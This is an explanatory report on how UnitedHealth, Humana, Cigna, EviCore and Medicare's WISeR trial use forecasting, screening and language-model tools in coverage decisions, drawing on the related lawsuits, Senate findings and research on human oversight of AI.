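On day 14 the coordinator collects the facility's records, including the therapist's notes. If she can't determine that the woman still qualifies, she has to refer the case to a medical director, who reviews the clinical information and decides whether the stay still meets Medicare's criteria. If he decides on day 15 that it does not, the facility gives the woman a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which must reach her at least two days before payment stops. Payment then ends on day 17. She receives a detailed explanation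 only if she appeals.

When Druga and Vogler signed their declarations, naviHealth had about 1,500 coordinators working on continued stays, 460 clinicians handling prior authorization, and the equivalent of 122 full-time medical directors. Coordinators and prior authorization clinicians outnumbered medical directors by about 16 to one. The directors also handle cases for other insurers and other kinds of facilities. Patients' contact with naviHealth is mostly through a coordinator, who also chooses which cases go to a doctor.

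The forecast can affect payment by influencing when the review happens, even if the medical director never sees the forecast. A second patient might have the same injury, the same progress and the same doubtful need for more therapy, but a forecast of 25 days because she is older. Her coordinator might schedule the review for day 23, so nobody at naviHealth would check whether she still qualifies until nine days later in her stay than for the first patient. A doctor would decide both cases under the same criteria, but the first patient could lose payment more than a week earlier.

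UnitedHealth's lawyers answer that periodic review is normal and that Medicare itself requires nursing facilities to assess patients on a schedule. This is a fair defense of having reviews, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about timing, since a fixed weekly review would treat both patients alike. However, weekly reviews for everyone would put long-stay patients through checks that a good forecast could spare them. The forecast's effect on timing is worrying mainly if reviews tend to end payment for people who still need care.

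A forecast can also shorten a stay without any denial. If the coordinator tells the woman's family in the first week that patients like her usually go home on day 16, the family and the facility may both plan around that date. She might then leave on day 16 even though her therapist thinks it is too soon. No medical director would have reviewed her case, and there would be no denial to count or appeal.

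### UnitedHealth's account and the staff targets

The patients' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, describe the same workflow very differently in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026). They allege that naviHealth calls the forecasts recommendations but does not let employees depart from them. The table below groups the claims by their kind of support.

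| Question | UnitedHealth's position | Patients' position and STAT's reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to deny care? | Only physicians, applying Medicare's criteria (sworn declaration) | The forecast dictates the decision (allegation) |
| Do medical directors rely on the forecast? | No (lawyers' brief) | Yes, in place of individual review (allegation) |
| Did the tool play a part in prior authorization? | Staff ran a report when they referred a case to a medical director, until May 2023 (sworn declaration) | UnitedHealth used it to deny admissions as well as continued stays (allegation) |
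| Does naviHealth use it for rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals? | No (sworn declaration) | The patients sought records on these hospitals but offered no evidence of its use there (court order) |
| Did managers hold staff to the forecast? | UnitedHealth denies the allegation (unsworn court pleading) | Managers set a target of staying within 1% of it (internal document, as STAT reported); staff who departed from it faced discipline (allegation) |

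The brief and the declarations differ on prior authorization. In the brief, UnitedHealth Group's lawyers wrote that medical directors decide "without relying on nH Predict" and have never relied on it to deny prior authorization, citing Druga for both claims. But Druga swore to something narrower, that naviHealth does not use the tool or its reports to deny care and that only physicians make denials. She also disclosed that from 2019 to May 2023, staff normally ran an nH Predict report whenever a clinician referred a prior authorization request to a medical director, and these were the cases in which a denial was possible. A director could have ignored the report, but it is reasonable to ask why staff ran one then if it had no bearing on the decision.

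The May 2023 date may matter for William Hull, one of the patients in the lawsuit. His family says that UnitedHealthcare wrongly refused him any skilled nursing care after a cardiac arrest. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that it received the request on July 19, 2023 and denied it on July 24. If Druga is right, naviHealth had stopped running the reports for such requests two months earlier. The family would then need evidence that staff kept using the tool or that it shaped the decision in some other way.

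STAT's reporting is the strongest public evidence against UnitedHealth's account. Its journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman obtained internal documents showing that managers wanted rehabilitation stays kept within 3% of the forecast in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. A former case manager, Amber Lynch, told them she lost her job after missing the target. UnitedHealth told STAT that the forecasting program was a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

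A target of 1% allows a difference of less than four hours on a 16-day forecast, so it only makes sense as an average over many patients. A coordinator with 100 patients, each forecast to stay 16 days, could exceed the total of 1,600 days by 16 days. Two extra weeks for the woman with the broken hip would use 14 of those 16 days. If the next patient also needed much longer than forecast, another would have to leave early to keep the coordinator within the target.

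Even an accurate forecast would often miss a 1% target by chance. If individual stays typically differ from the forecast by eight days, the average for 100 patients will typically be off by about 0.8 days, or 5%. To stay within 1% year after year, a coordinator would have to influence when patients leave. If managers measured the whole company instead, the chance error over 10,000 patients would fall to about 0.08 days, or 0.5%. The importance of the target therefore depends on whether managers applied it to individual coordinators, and on what happened to those who missed it.

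UnitedHealth's sworn account and STAT's documents could both be accurate. Druga describes who signs a denial and under which criteria. A target would influence the coordinator's earlier decisions about when to review a case, whether to encourage a family to plan for discharge and whether the case is doubtful enough to refer to a physician. The forecast could therefore determine which cases reach a physician, even if the physician judges each one honestly. But the target does not prove that UnitedHealth denied care to people who qualified for it. Coordinators could also have met it by arranging home care sooner, and a physician who received more referrals could have refused to deny coverage where the case for denial was weak.

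### The Senate subcommittee's denial rates

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained internal documents and data from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. Its Democratic majority staff published the results on October 17, 2024 as *Refusal of Recovery*. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

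CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly steady, but the company required advance approval for more of that care. In 2021, it also began a project that used AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities, and it later projected savings of about $77 million over three years. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after it trained staff to handle those requests. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each denied requests for post-acute care at about three times their overall denial rates, and Humana denied them at more than 16 times its overall rate.

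All three companies disputed the report. UnitedHealth said the staff had mischaracterized its practices and overlooked Medicare criteria that call for closer scrutiny of post-acute care. The company's own figures in the report show that UnitedHealthcare refused a much larger share of requests in 2022 than in 2019, but the reason for the increase is less clear.

The patients' lawyers link the rise in denials to nH Predict, and the timing fits, because naviHealth started work for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019. But naviHealth brought its own reviewers, procedures and managers as well as the software. If those reviewers applied Medicare's criteria more strictly than their predecessors, denials would have risen even without a forecast. UnitedHealthcare was also automating other parts of its review. In 2021 it approved a separate system for machine-assisted prior authorization, and in late 2022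 a working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal.

The rate also measures the wrong thing for this purpose, because it counts requests for prior authorization, while nH Predict is used mainly in continued-stay review, on Druga's account. A notice that ends a stay already under way probably doesn't appear in the figure. Riebel and colleagues blur this difference when they describe the 22.7% as denials of care that providers thought should continue. The rate also combines skilled nursing with rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, where Druga swore that naviHealth doesn't use the tool. Insurers refuse a far larger share of requests for those hospitals, so the combined rate could rise just because more of the requests were for hospital care. The ninefold increase for skilled nursing alone is better evidence for the patients, because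 naviHealth used the forecasts there.

The years are hard to compare. naviHealth was already at work for half of 2019, so that year is not a clean baseline. In 2020, UnitedHealthcare and other insurers suspended some prior authorization because of the pandemic, which affected the number of requests and the kind of patient who needed authorization. The largest increases came in 2021 and 2022, well after the software was introduced. Managers may have relied on it more over time, or the increases may have had another cause.

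An increase from 8.7% to 22.7% is probably too large to be explained by sicker patients or worse paperwork, and most likely reflects a change in how UnitedHealthcare reviewed requests. To measure the forecast's effect, a researcher would need to compare patients with similar clinical notes but different forecasts. If payment regularly ended sooner for patients with shorter forecasts, the tool would be a likely cause. The Senate staff did not publish such data, but UnitedHealth should have it.

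### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for his rehabilitation for about 19 days. HEALTH CARE un-covered recounts that his family disagreed with the decision to stop paying and covered nearly a year of care themselves until he died. His estate and another family sued in federal court in Minnesota on November 14, 2023, and more patients later joined. UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's records show the fractures and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies that nH Predict made the decision.

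Riebel and colleagues list similar denials for the other patients: after about 8 days for Darlene Buckner, 10 for Carol Clemens, 13 for Jackie Martin and 14 for Glennette Kell. Frank Perry went into care four times, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. The lawyers infer that a common system produced these denials. The lengths alone can't prove it, because people often need two or three weeks in a nursing facility and the lawyers chose these cases. Comparing each cutoff with the patient's forecast and the notes from the last days in care would reveal more. UnitedHealth has filed a medical director's review form for one of Perry's stays with the court under seal.

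The complaint's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is based on denials reversed on appeal, not on a test of the tool's forecasts.

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the case because the Medicare statute overrides state law on how these plans make coverage decisions. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract survived. Both depend on the plan's Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a member's benefits. UnitedHealthcare told members in that document that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Tunheim saw the question as whether the company kept that promise when it allegedly used AI. In June 2025, he refused UnitedHealth's request to reconsider but confirmed that the patients could rely only on the document's terms.

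The patients have to show that the people named in the contract did not really make the decisions. They could win without proving that any single denial was medically wrong, so the court does not have to decide whether Lokken still needed daily therapy on day 20. UnitedHealth can point to a physician's name on each denial, but the patients argue that a physician isn't deciding if the company requires its staff to follow the forecast. The phrase "clinical services staff" may help UnitedHealth, since it plausibly includes care coordinators, and the contract does not forbid them to consult software.

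UnitedHealth next tried to limit the evidence by proposing that the parties first exchange documents only on whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. It would then ask for judgment in its favor. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected the proposal in September 2025. The two sides then disagreed over what the company had to produce, and she settled most of that dispute in an *Order* dated March 9, 2026 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota).

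| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing care | Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | The same material for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |
| nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians; the names of its developers | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
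| Money | Records of the naviHealth purchase that concern post-acute claims or expected savings | UnitedHealth's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into nH Predict or other AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Employees | Evaluations, pay and discipline of post-acute care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
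| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | |

Becker's reports that the company must also identify the medical directors and care coordinators involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class. They can testify about what they saw on their screens and what their managers expected. Their testimony and the records on evaluations and discipline should show whether the 1% target existed as STAT described it and whether missing it had consequences.

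Elkins allowed documents from 2017 onward because she considered changes in training, incentives and denials after July 2019 relevant to the claims. In support, she cited the Senate figures and wrote that denials had more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict. She was ruling only on which documents the patients could see, so she did not decide what caused the rise, and she left for later whether the tool makes coverage decisions. She excluded rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals because Druga had sworn that naviHealth does not use the tool there and the patients offered no contrary evidence.

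Without the source code and data, the patients' experts can't rebuild the program or measure how accurate it is. They may not need to, because the contract claims concern how employees used the forecasts, and an inaccurate forecast that everyone ignored would not break the contract. But without that access, the public may not get a good measure of how often nH Predict is wrong, even after a full trial.

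Elkins moved the deadline for UnitedHealth to hand over the documents from March 30 to April 29 after the company cited the volume of data and records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

The parties are now preparing to argue over class certification, the judge's decision on whether a few patients can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The proposed class consists of UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage members who lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 14, 2019. UnitedHealth argues that each denial depended on the individual patient's medical facts, so a single trial for all of them would be unworkable. The patients reply that they are challenging one system that the company applied to everyone. Their argument is stronger if coordinators followed the forecast closely,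 and weaker if they often departed from it for recorded clinical reasons.

The same problem affects how the patients measure their losses. To work out what each person should have received, the court would have to reopen thousands of medical files. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) therefore argues that the loss can be measured another way, because members overpaid for their insurance when they did not get the human review they had been promised. It seeks compensation for the breach itself as an alternative. The overpayment theory avoids the medical questions, but many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond the standard Medicare one, so it may be hard to say how much some members overpaid.

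UnitedHealth also invokes the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally do not award damages that would effectively change a price filed with a regulator. Insurers submit their Medicare Advantage bids to CMS. The patients objected that the company had raised this defense far too late, but the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that Elkins allowed it on September 1, 2026. If the defense succeeds, the patients might have to rely on losses that differ from person to person, which would make a class harder to certify.

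As of early October 2026, the court had not certified a class, and the docket kept by Georgetown Law listed no motion for certification. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set deadlines of December 31, 2026 for that motion and March 2027 for UnitedHealth's opposition, and a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. Elkins has since given the patients until October 14 to disclose their experts, and the court issued another scheduling order on September 18, so the later dates may also have changed.

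### *Barrows v. Humana*

Humana also hired naviHealth and faces a similar suit in federal court in Kentucky. JoAnne Barrows, an 86-year-old plaintiff from Minnesota, broke her leg in a fall in November 2021. According to her complaint, her doctor told her to put no weight on the leg for six weeks, but Humana stopped paying for her rehabilitation after about two weeks. She alleges that Humana relied on nH Predict. Humana has said that it keeps a "human in the loop" when it uses such tools and that only physician medical directors deny coverage.

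If the complaint is accurate, Barrows's restriction is the kind of fact that should change a forecast. A patient who can't yet put weight on one leg will make slow progress in walking, whatever similar patients did, and Barrows's doctor had already set the date when the six weeks would end. A program might take the restriction into account, but only if someone entered it and the model was built to use it. Even with the doctor's instruction in the file, Humana could argue that she needed time to heal more than daily skilled therapy, and that she could wait somewhere less expensive. Medicare's criteria would require a reviewer to decide this from her condition and living arrangements.

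The Kentucky case has produced less public evidence than *Lokken*. An undated list of pending health cases, Georgetown Law's *award damages to plaintiffs*, gives its status as "briefing is ongoing." The case could eventually help to distinguish the effect of the software from that of its owner, UnitedHealth. Humana bought naviHealth's services without owning the business, so it had its own managers and reasons to save money. If Humana's payments also tended to stop near the forecast date, UnitedHealth's staff targets could not be the whole explanation. If they did not, the way UnitedHealth managed its coordinators would look more important than the forecast itself.

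## What the insurer's reviewer sees and signs

Length-of-stay forecasts affect a fairly small group of patients. Screening software affects far more, because it determines which requests an insurer approves immediately and which go to a person who may refuse them.

In July 2026, UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports similar statements from Cigna and Aetna. Stacie Sutter, an executive at Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, told TechTarget that this is technically true, but that software picks the cases a clinician will consider denying and affects what the file looks like when it reaches the clinician. Ensemble works for the insurers' opponents in these disputes,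 but her account fits what several insurers told the NAIC about their own software.

The statement may not hold for the whole industry. A few insurers in the NAIC's survey said they already used AI to review requests for denial, although some may have meant software that only recommends a denial.

### From the request to the reviewer's screen

Suppose the facility asks the insurer to cover two more weeks of care for the woman with the broken hip, and sends 30 pages of notes. A screening program pulls out the facts that the coverage criteria mention, such as how far she walks and how often she has therapy. It checks them against the criteria, or estimates how likely a reviewer is to approve. If the result is good enough, the insurer sends an approval within minutes, and none of its clinicians reads the request or the notes. If not, the request joins a queue for a nurse or care coordinator,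 who may pass it to a medical director. Products differ and insurers rarely publish their review screens, but the medical director might see a half-page summary, a list of criteria marked as met or unmet, and a suggested action.

The sorting changes how often the medical director sees a problem. If 100 of every 1,000 requests fail the criteria, a doctor who read them all would find a problem in one out of ten. If the software approves 700 sound requests by itself, the doctor reads the other 300 and finds a problem in one out of three. After some months, the doctor may start to expect a problem in each file. Sutter said she was not accusing physicians of bias, and the doctor may well judge every case fairly. But a patient whose request the software could not approve now has it reviewed among requests that are often refused.

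The program's summary can also influence the medical director's decision. The therapist may have recorded the three steps at the woman's front door on page 22, under "home setup." If the criteria don't mention stairs, the program may leave the steps out of the summary. The medical director then reads only that she walks 40 meters with a walker, and he has no particular reason to open page 22. If the screen also suggests "criteria not met, consider therapy at home," he starts from that conclusion and has to find a reason to reject it.

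Automatic approval helps patients with straightforward requests, who would otherwise wait days for an answer. It could also help the woman if the insurer used the time saved to read difficult files more carefully, but the insurer could just as easily employ fewer reviewers.

Facilities and doctors don't know what the software looks for, because insurers often treat it as proprietary. Sutter described a choice: add much more detail to every request, with no guarantee that it will help, or send the standard paperwork at a higher risk of delay or denial. Many providers now use AI to write fuller notes. As a result, a patient's chance of a quick approval may depend partly on how well her facility writes for the insurer's program, which has little to do with how much care she needs.

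### EviCore's adjustable threshold

EviCore, a Cigna-owned company that also reviews prior authorization requests for many other insurers, has the best-known screening program with an adjustable threshold. In October 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the program, which some insiders called "the dial," estimates each request's chance of approval, and that EviCore can change the cutoff for sending requests to a reviewer.

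As an invented example of how such a threshold works, suppose EviCore receives 1,000 requests and can send its reviewers either those that score below 75% or those that score below 95%.

| Estimated chance of approval | Requests | Share refused if a reviewer sees them | Denials with a 75% threshold | Denials with a 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | No review | 0 | 0 |
| 75% to just under 95% | 250 | 12% | 0 | 30 |
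| Under 75% | 150 | 40% | 60 | 60 |
| All requests | 1,000 | | 60 | 90 |

Raising the threshold increases denials by half, although the criteria haven't changed and the reviewers judge each case as they did before. Another 220 patients in the middle group wait longer for approval.

The 30 extra denials may be correct. The lower threshold may have let through requests that fail the criteria, and an insurer can reasonably say that it should catch them. No threshold is neutral, but the choice would matter less if the company made it by checking samples of approved and refused requests for mistakes. A company that raises the threshold to reach a savings goal is using it to control spending. EviCore had a reason to do this, because it told insurers to expect about three dollars of savings for each dollar they paid it. Cigna said the program serves to speed up approvals, and the same program can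 do either, depending on where the threshold is set.

A medical director can't correct for the threshold, because he sees only the cases it selects for his review. State laws that require a physician to make each denial don't obviously restrict the threshold either, though the Texas law might.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is much simpler than a scoring program. For certain tests and treatments, Cigna lists the diagnoses it accepts as reasons for providing them. When a bill arrives, after the patient has had the service, the system compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. Cigna can pay automatically if they match; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director for denial as not medically necessary.

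ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PxDx system in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Medical directors signed the denials in batches, without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, and two others denied more than 80,000 and 63,000. If the total covers the same two months, those three doctors signed most of the denials. Each month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled.

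The reporters could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, so the 300,000 denials don't give a denial rate.

Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who led the work on PxDx at Cigna, explained that an ordinary denial passes through a nurse and a doctor and can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills than to question them. PxDx changed this. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can detect nerve damage from diabetes and which it had been paying for without review. It estimated internally that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test to the list. The savings come to roughly $135 per denial, probably less than an ordinary review would have cost, so denying these claims was worthwhile only if the review was nearly free.

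Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, was one who did. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and a blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside reviewer read his record and ruled for him seven months after the test.

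Muney said that the list targeted care that was unneeded or even harmful, and that Cigna had a right to refuse it. A list also treats everyone alike, which tired reviewers may not do. But two codes may not match because the doctor ordered a pointless test, because the billing office entered the wrong code, or because the patient had a good reason for the test that no code on the claim showed. Someone has to look at the record or call the doctor's office to find out which it was.

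Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that doctors do not reject claims without examining them, and that a review after the service cannot deny anyone care. The last point is literally true, but a patient who has just paid $350 may skip the next test.

Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked Cigna for its PxDx appeal figures. ProPublica reported that she cited an overturn rate of about 80% for prior authorization denials and argued that, if Cigna's commercial plans were similar, PxDx was making people pay for care their insurance should cover. Her comparison is weak because the 80% rate is for requests made before treatment, and because people tend to appeal the denials they have the best chance of reversing.

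### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, four months after the article. In 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes the patients' allegations are true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

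The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because, by the patients' own account, doctors used PxDx. Drozd held that this wording does not let an algorithm decide just because a medical director "pushes the button," even if the court gives Cigna the benefit of the doubt in reading its own plans. He applied the same reasoning to a California law that lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

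This is probably the clearest judicial statement so far that a doctor's signature isn't enough. But it interprets only these plans and one state's law, and it could matter little if the evidence shows that Cigna's doctors did more than sign.

Drozd also narrowed the case. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, so the patients are now challenging how Cigna decided and asking the court to change Cigna's practice, much as the patients in *Lokken* are contesting who made the decisions. He also found that three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and that these three had received none. The patients offered no evidence against this. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named and whose claim was for an ultrasound. Patients evidently find it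 hard to tell what kind of review they got. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, says he learned about PxDx from the ProPublica article.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. A fixed list of codes may fall outside some legal definitions of AI, but the label makes no difference to a patient who wants to know whether a doctor considered her case.

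In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides signed, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim." Cigna did not mention the patient's clinical notes. So even if the doctors took longer than ProPublica reported, they may have had little to read beyond the codes the system had already compared.

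Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna and the patients, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, asked the court to let them question Cigna's last corporate witness from October 13 to 15 and to set October 29 as the deadline for the patients to ask to represent a class. Both sides are sharing evidence with *Snyder*, a similar case in Connecticut. Cigna says a class would be unworkable because each test has its own coverage policy and many patients never appealed. The patients answer that one process denied all their claims.

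### Language models that summarize and draft

PxDx compares two codes, while a language model can go through all 30 pages of the woman's notes in seconds. This could improve reviews, because a medical director with ten minutes may never reach page 22. A summary that links each statement to its page would let him check the important ones.

Insurers have published very little about how often these models make mistakes. Sutter told TechTarget that Ensemble had a 92% success rate in a project with a national insurer, in which software on both sides handles prior authorization for radiology and returns an answer within an hour. She seems to mean requests that went through without human involvement. That measures how smoothly the system runs, and the 92% could include requests a careful reviewer would have refused. Radiology requests also tend to be more standardized than requests for a nursing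 stay.

Research on medical summaries gives a rough idea of the errors to expect. In *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences in tests of notes that a language model wrote from medical consultations. The model invented something in about 1.5% of sentences, and the omission rate was about 3.5%. At the first rate, a 20-sentence summary for a medical director would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one invention, if the errors fell independently. Newer models may do better, and the study did not test insurance review.

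Omissions are probably more dangerous here than false statements. A medical director can check a false statement against the notes, but if the summary leaves out the stairs, he has nothing to check.

Van Terheyden became suspicious partly because his denial letter was so vague. A language model could have written him a fluent paragraph about his bone pain and vitamin D, whether or not a doctor had thought about either. As insurers adopt language models to draft these letters, patients and regulators will no longer be able to treat a detailed letter as a sign of careful review.

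Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, studied these tools with three colleagues in *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review* (2026). Their article is a policy analysis that draws on earlier research and their work assessing AI tools for Stanford's hospitals, so it does not measure how often insurers' software is wrong. They see faster decisions and less paperwork as the main benefits. Mello told KFF Health News that the team had found "real positives alongside the risks."

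Her main warning is that programs trained on past denials could "replicate a bad human system" or make it worse. Appeals would correct few of the errors in the data. Suppose 200 of an insurer's past denials were wrong. If 5% of patients appeal, as Cigna expected for PxDx, and the wrongly denied are no likelier than others to do so, about ten of those 200 denials will be appealed. Even if the insurer reverses all ten, the program will be trained on the other 190 as if they were correct. Wrongly denied patients may appeal more often, but most of the errors would remain. An insurer could reduce the problem by having independent clinicians re-decide a sample of old cases from the full notes, and training the program on their decisions.

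### When a signature is a real review

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt a test from earlier work for whether oversight is effective: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognize an error, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organization creates an illusion of control if it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Neither paper is about insurers, but the test applies well to a medical director.

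The reviewer needs the power to approve the woman's two weeks himself, without having to justify the approval to a manager if a denial would need no justification. To recognize an error, he needs the full notes and the training to understand them. A retired pediatrician may not know how a hip fracture usually heals, or how much three steps matter to someone who has just learned to use a walker. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the PxDx claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

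It would also help if the medical director read the notes and recorded a provisional decision before seeing the software's suggestion. Otherwise, when he agrees with the software, nobody, including him, can tell whether he reached that conclusion on his own or merely accepted it. Experiments on automation bias give reason to worry that he merely accepted it. This takes longer, so an insurer might require it only when the software suggests a denial.

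Targets weaken reviewers' motivation to look for errors. naviHealth's coordinators reportedly had a target tied to the forecast, and Cigna's doctors got monthly counts of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. These counts were not quotas, but a doctor who sees a colleague clear 60,000 claims in a month can guess that the company values volume. An insurer could also include the number of each doctor's denials that were reversed.

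All this takes time, and a doctor's denial count shows how much an insurer allows. Two months contain about 40 working days, or 320 hours at eight hours a day. The Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in that time could have spent at most 9.5 seconds on each, even if she had done nothing else. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds, they would have taken her about 40 hours. The table shows how many full-time doctors Cigna would have needed for all 300,000 denials.

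| Time per case | Total doctor hours | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 156 |

Reviewing a vitamin D test with the record open might take only two or three minutes, while reviewing the woman's 30 pages could easily take 15. If a doctor costs the insurer $200 an hour, ten minutes cost about $33, well below the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each nerve test, though the insurer would also have to pay someone to obtain the records. For the cheapest services, the insurer might do better to ask the doctor's office for a corrected code or pay the claim.

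Faas and colleagues gave four groups of three people only 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. That is about 15 seconds per answer, 12 times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly had per item. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some looked instead for borderline cases or for mistakes the system seemed prone to make. The researchers wanted to learn what such people need from their software, so they did not measure how many errors the groups missed.

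An insurer should also record how often its medical directors override the software, but this number means little without a count of the software's errors. Suppose the software suggests 1,000 denials and a medical director overrides ten. If a separate audit finds that 100 of the suggestions were wrong, the director caught at most a tenth of the errors. If it finds that only ten were wrong, the director may have caught them all. Insurers could learn more by occasionally giving reviewers a case with a deliberately wrong suggestion, as long as a second doctor made the real decision.

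Even a careful medical director sees one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend further layers of oversight, in which other people monitor the system's overall results and can change it. At an insurer, these people could notice that a new threshold had raised denials by half, or that summaries kept failing to mention stairs.

Without such checks, patients often have to expose the errors themselves. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) collects 31 US lawsuits and reports of harm involving AI in health care. Hospitals and developers mostly withdrew faulty tools after the doctors who used them complained, whereas companies often kept using tools that affected coverage until patients sued. The collection relies heavily on allegations and lists *Lokken* and *Kisting-Leung* twice each, so its counts are unreliable. The difference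 is still plausible, because a doctor whose software gives bad advice sees the patient again, while an insurer's medical director usually doesn't learn what happened after he signed.

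## Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorization

EviCore markets its reviews to private insurers partly as a way to save money. The US government ties payment to savings more directly in a six-state trial that began in January 2026. CMS pays technology companies a share of what traditional Medicare saves when the companies refuse a request for care.

CMS named the trial the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it through 2031. WISeR does not apply to nursing stays, so it would not affect the woman with the broken hip even if she had traditional Medicare.

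CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), which invited companies to apply, gives the agency's reasons for the trial. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more. The commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment estimated that the program spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. CMS had also tried prior authorization on a small scale, for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, and evaluators found no harmful effect on emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

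### How a request moves through WISeR

The trial began with 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, fusion of bones in the neck, implants that stimulate nerves, surgery to clean out arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. CMS chose services that already had published coverage criteria and left out emergency care and anything that would be dangerous to delay.

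Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) lists one company for each state in the trial: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

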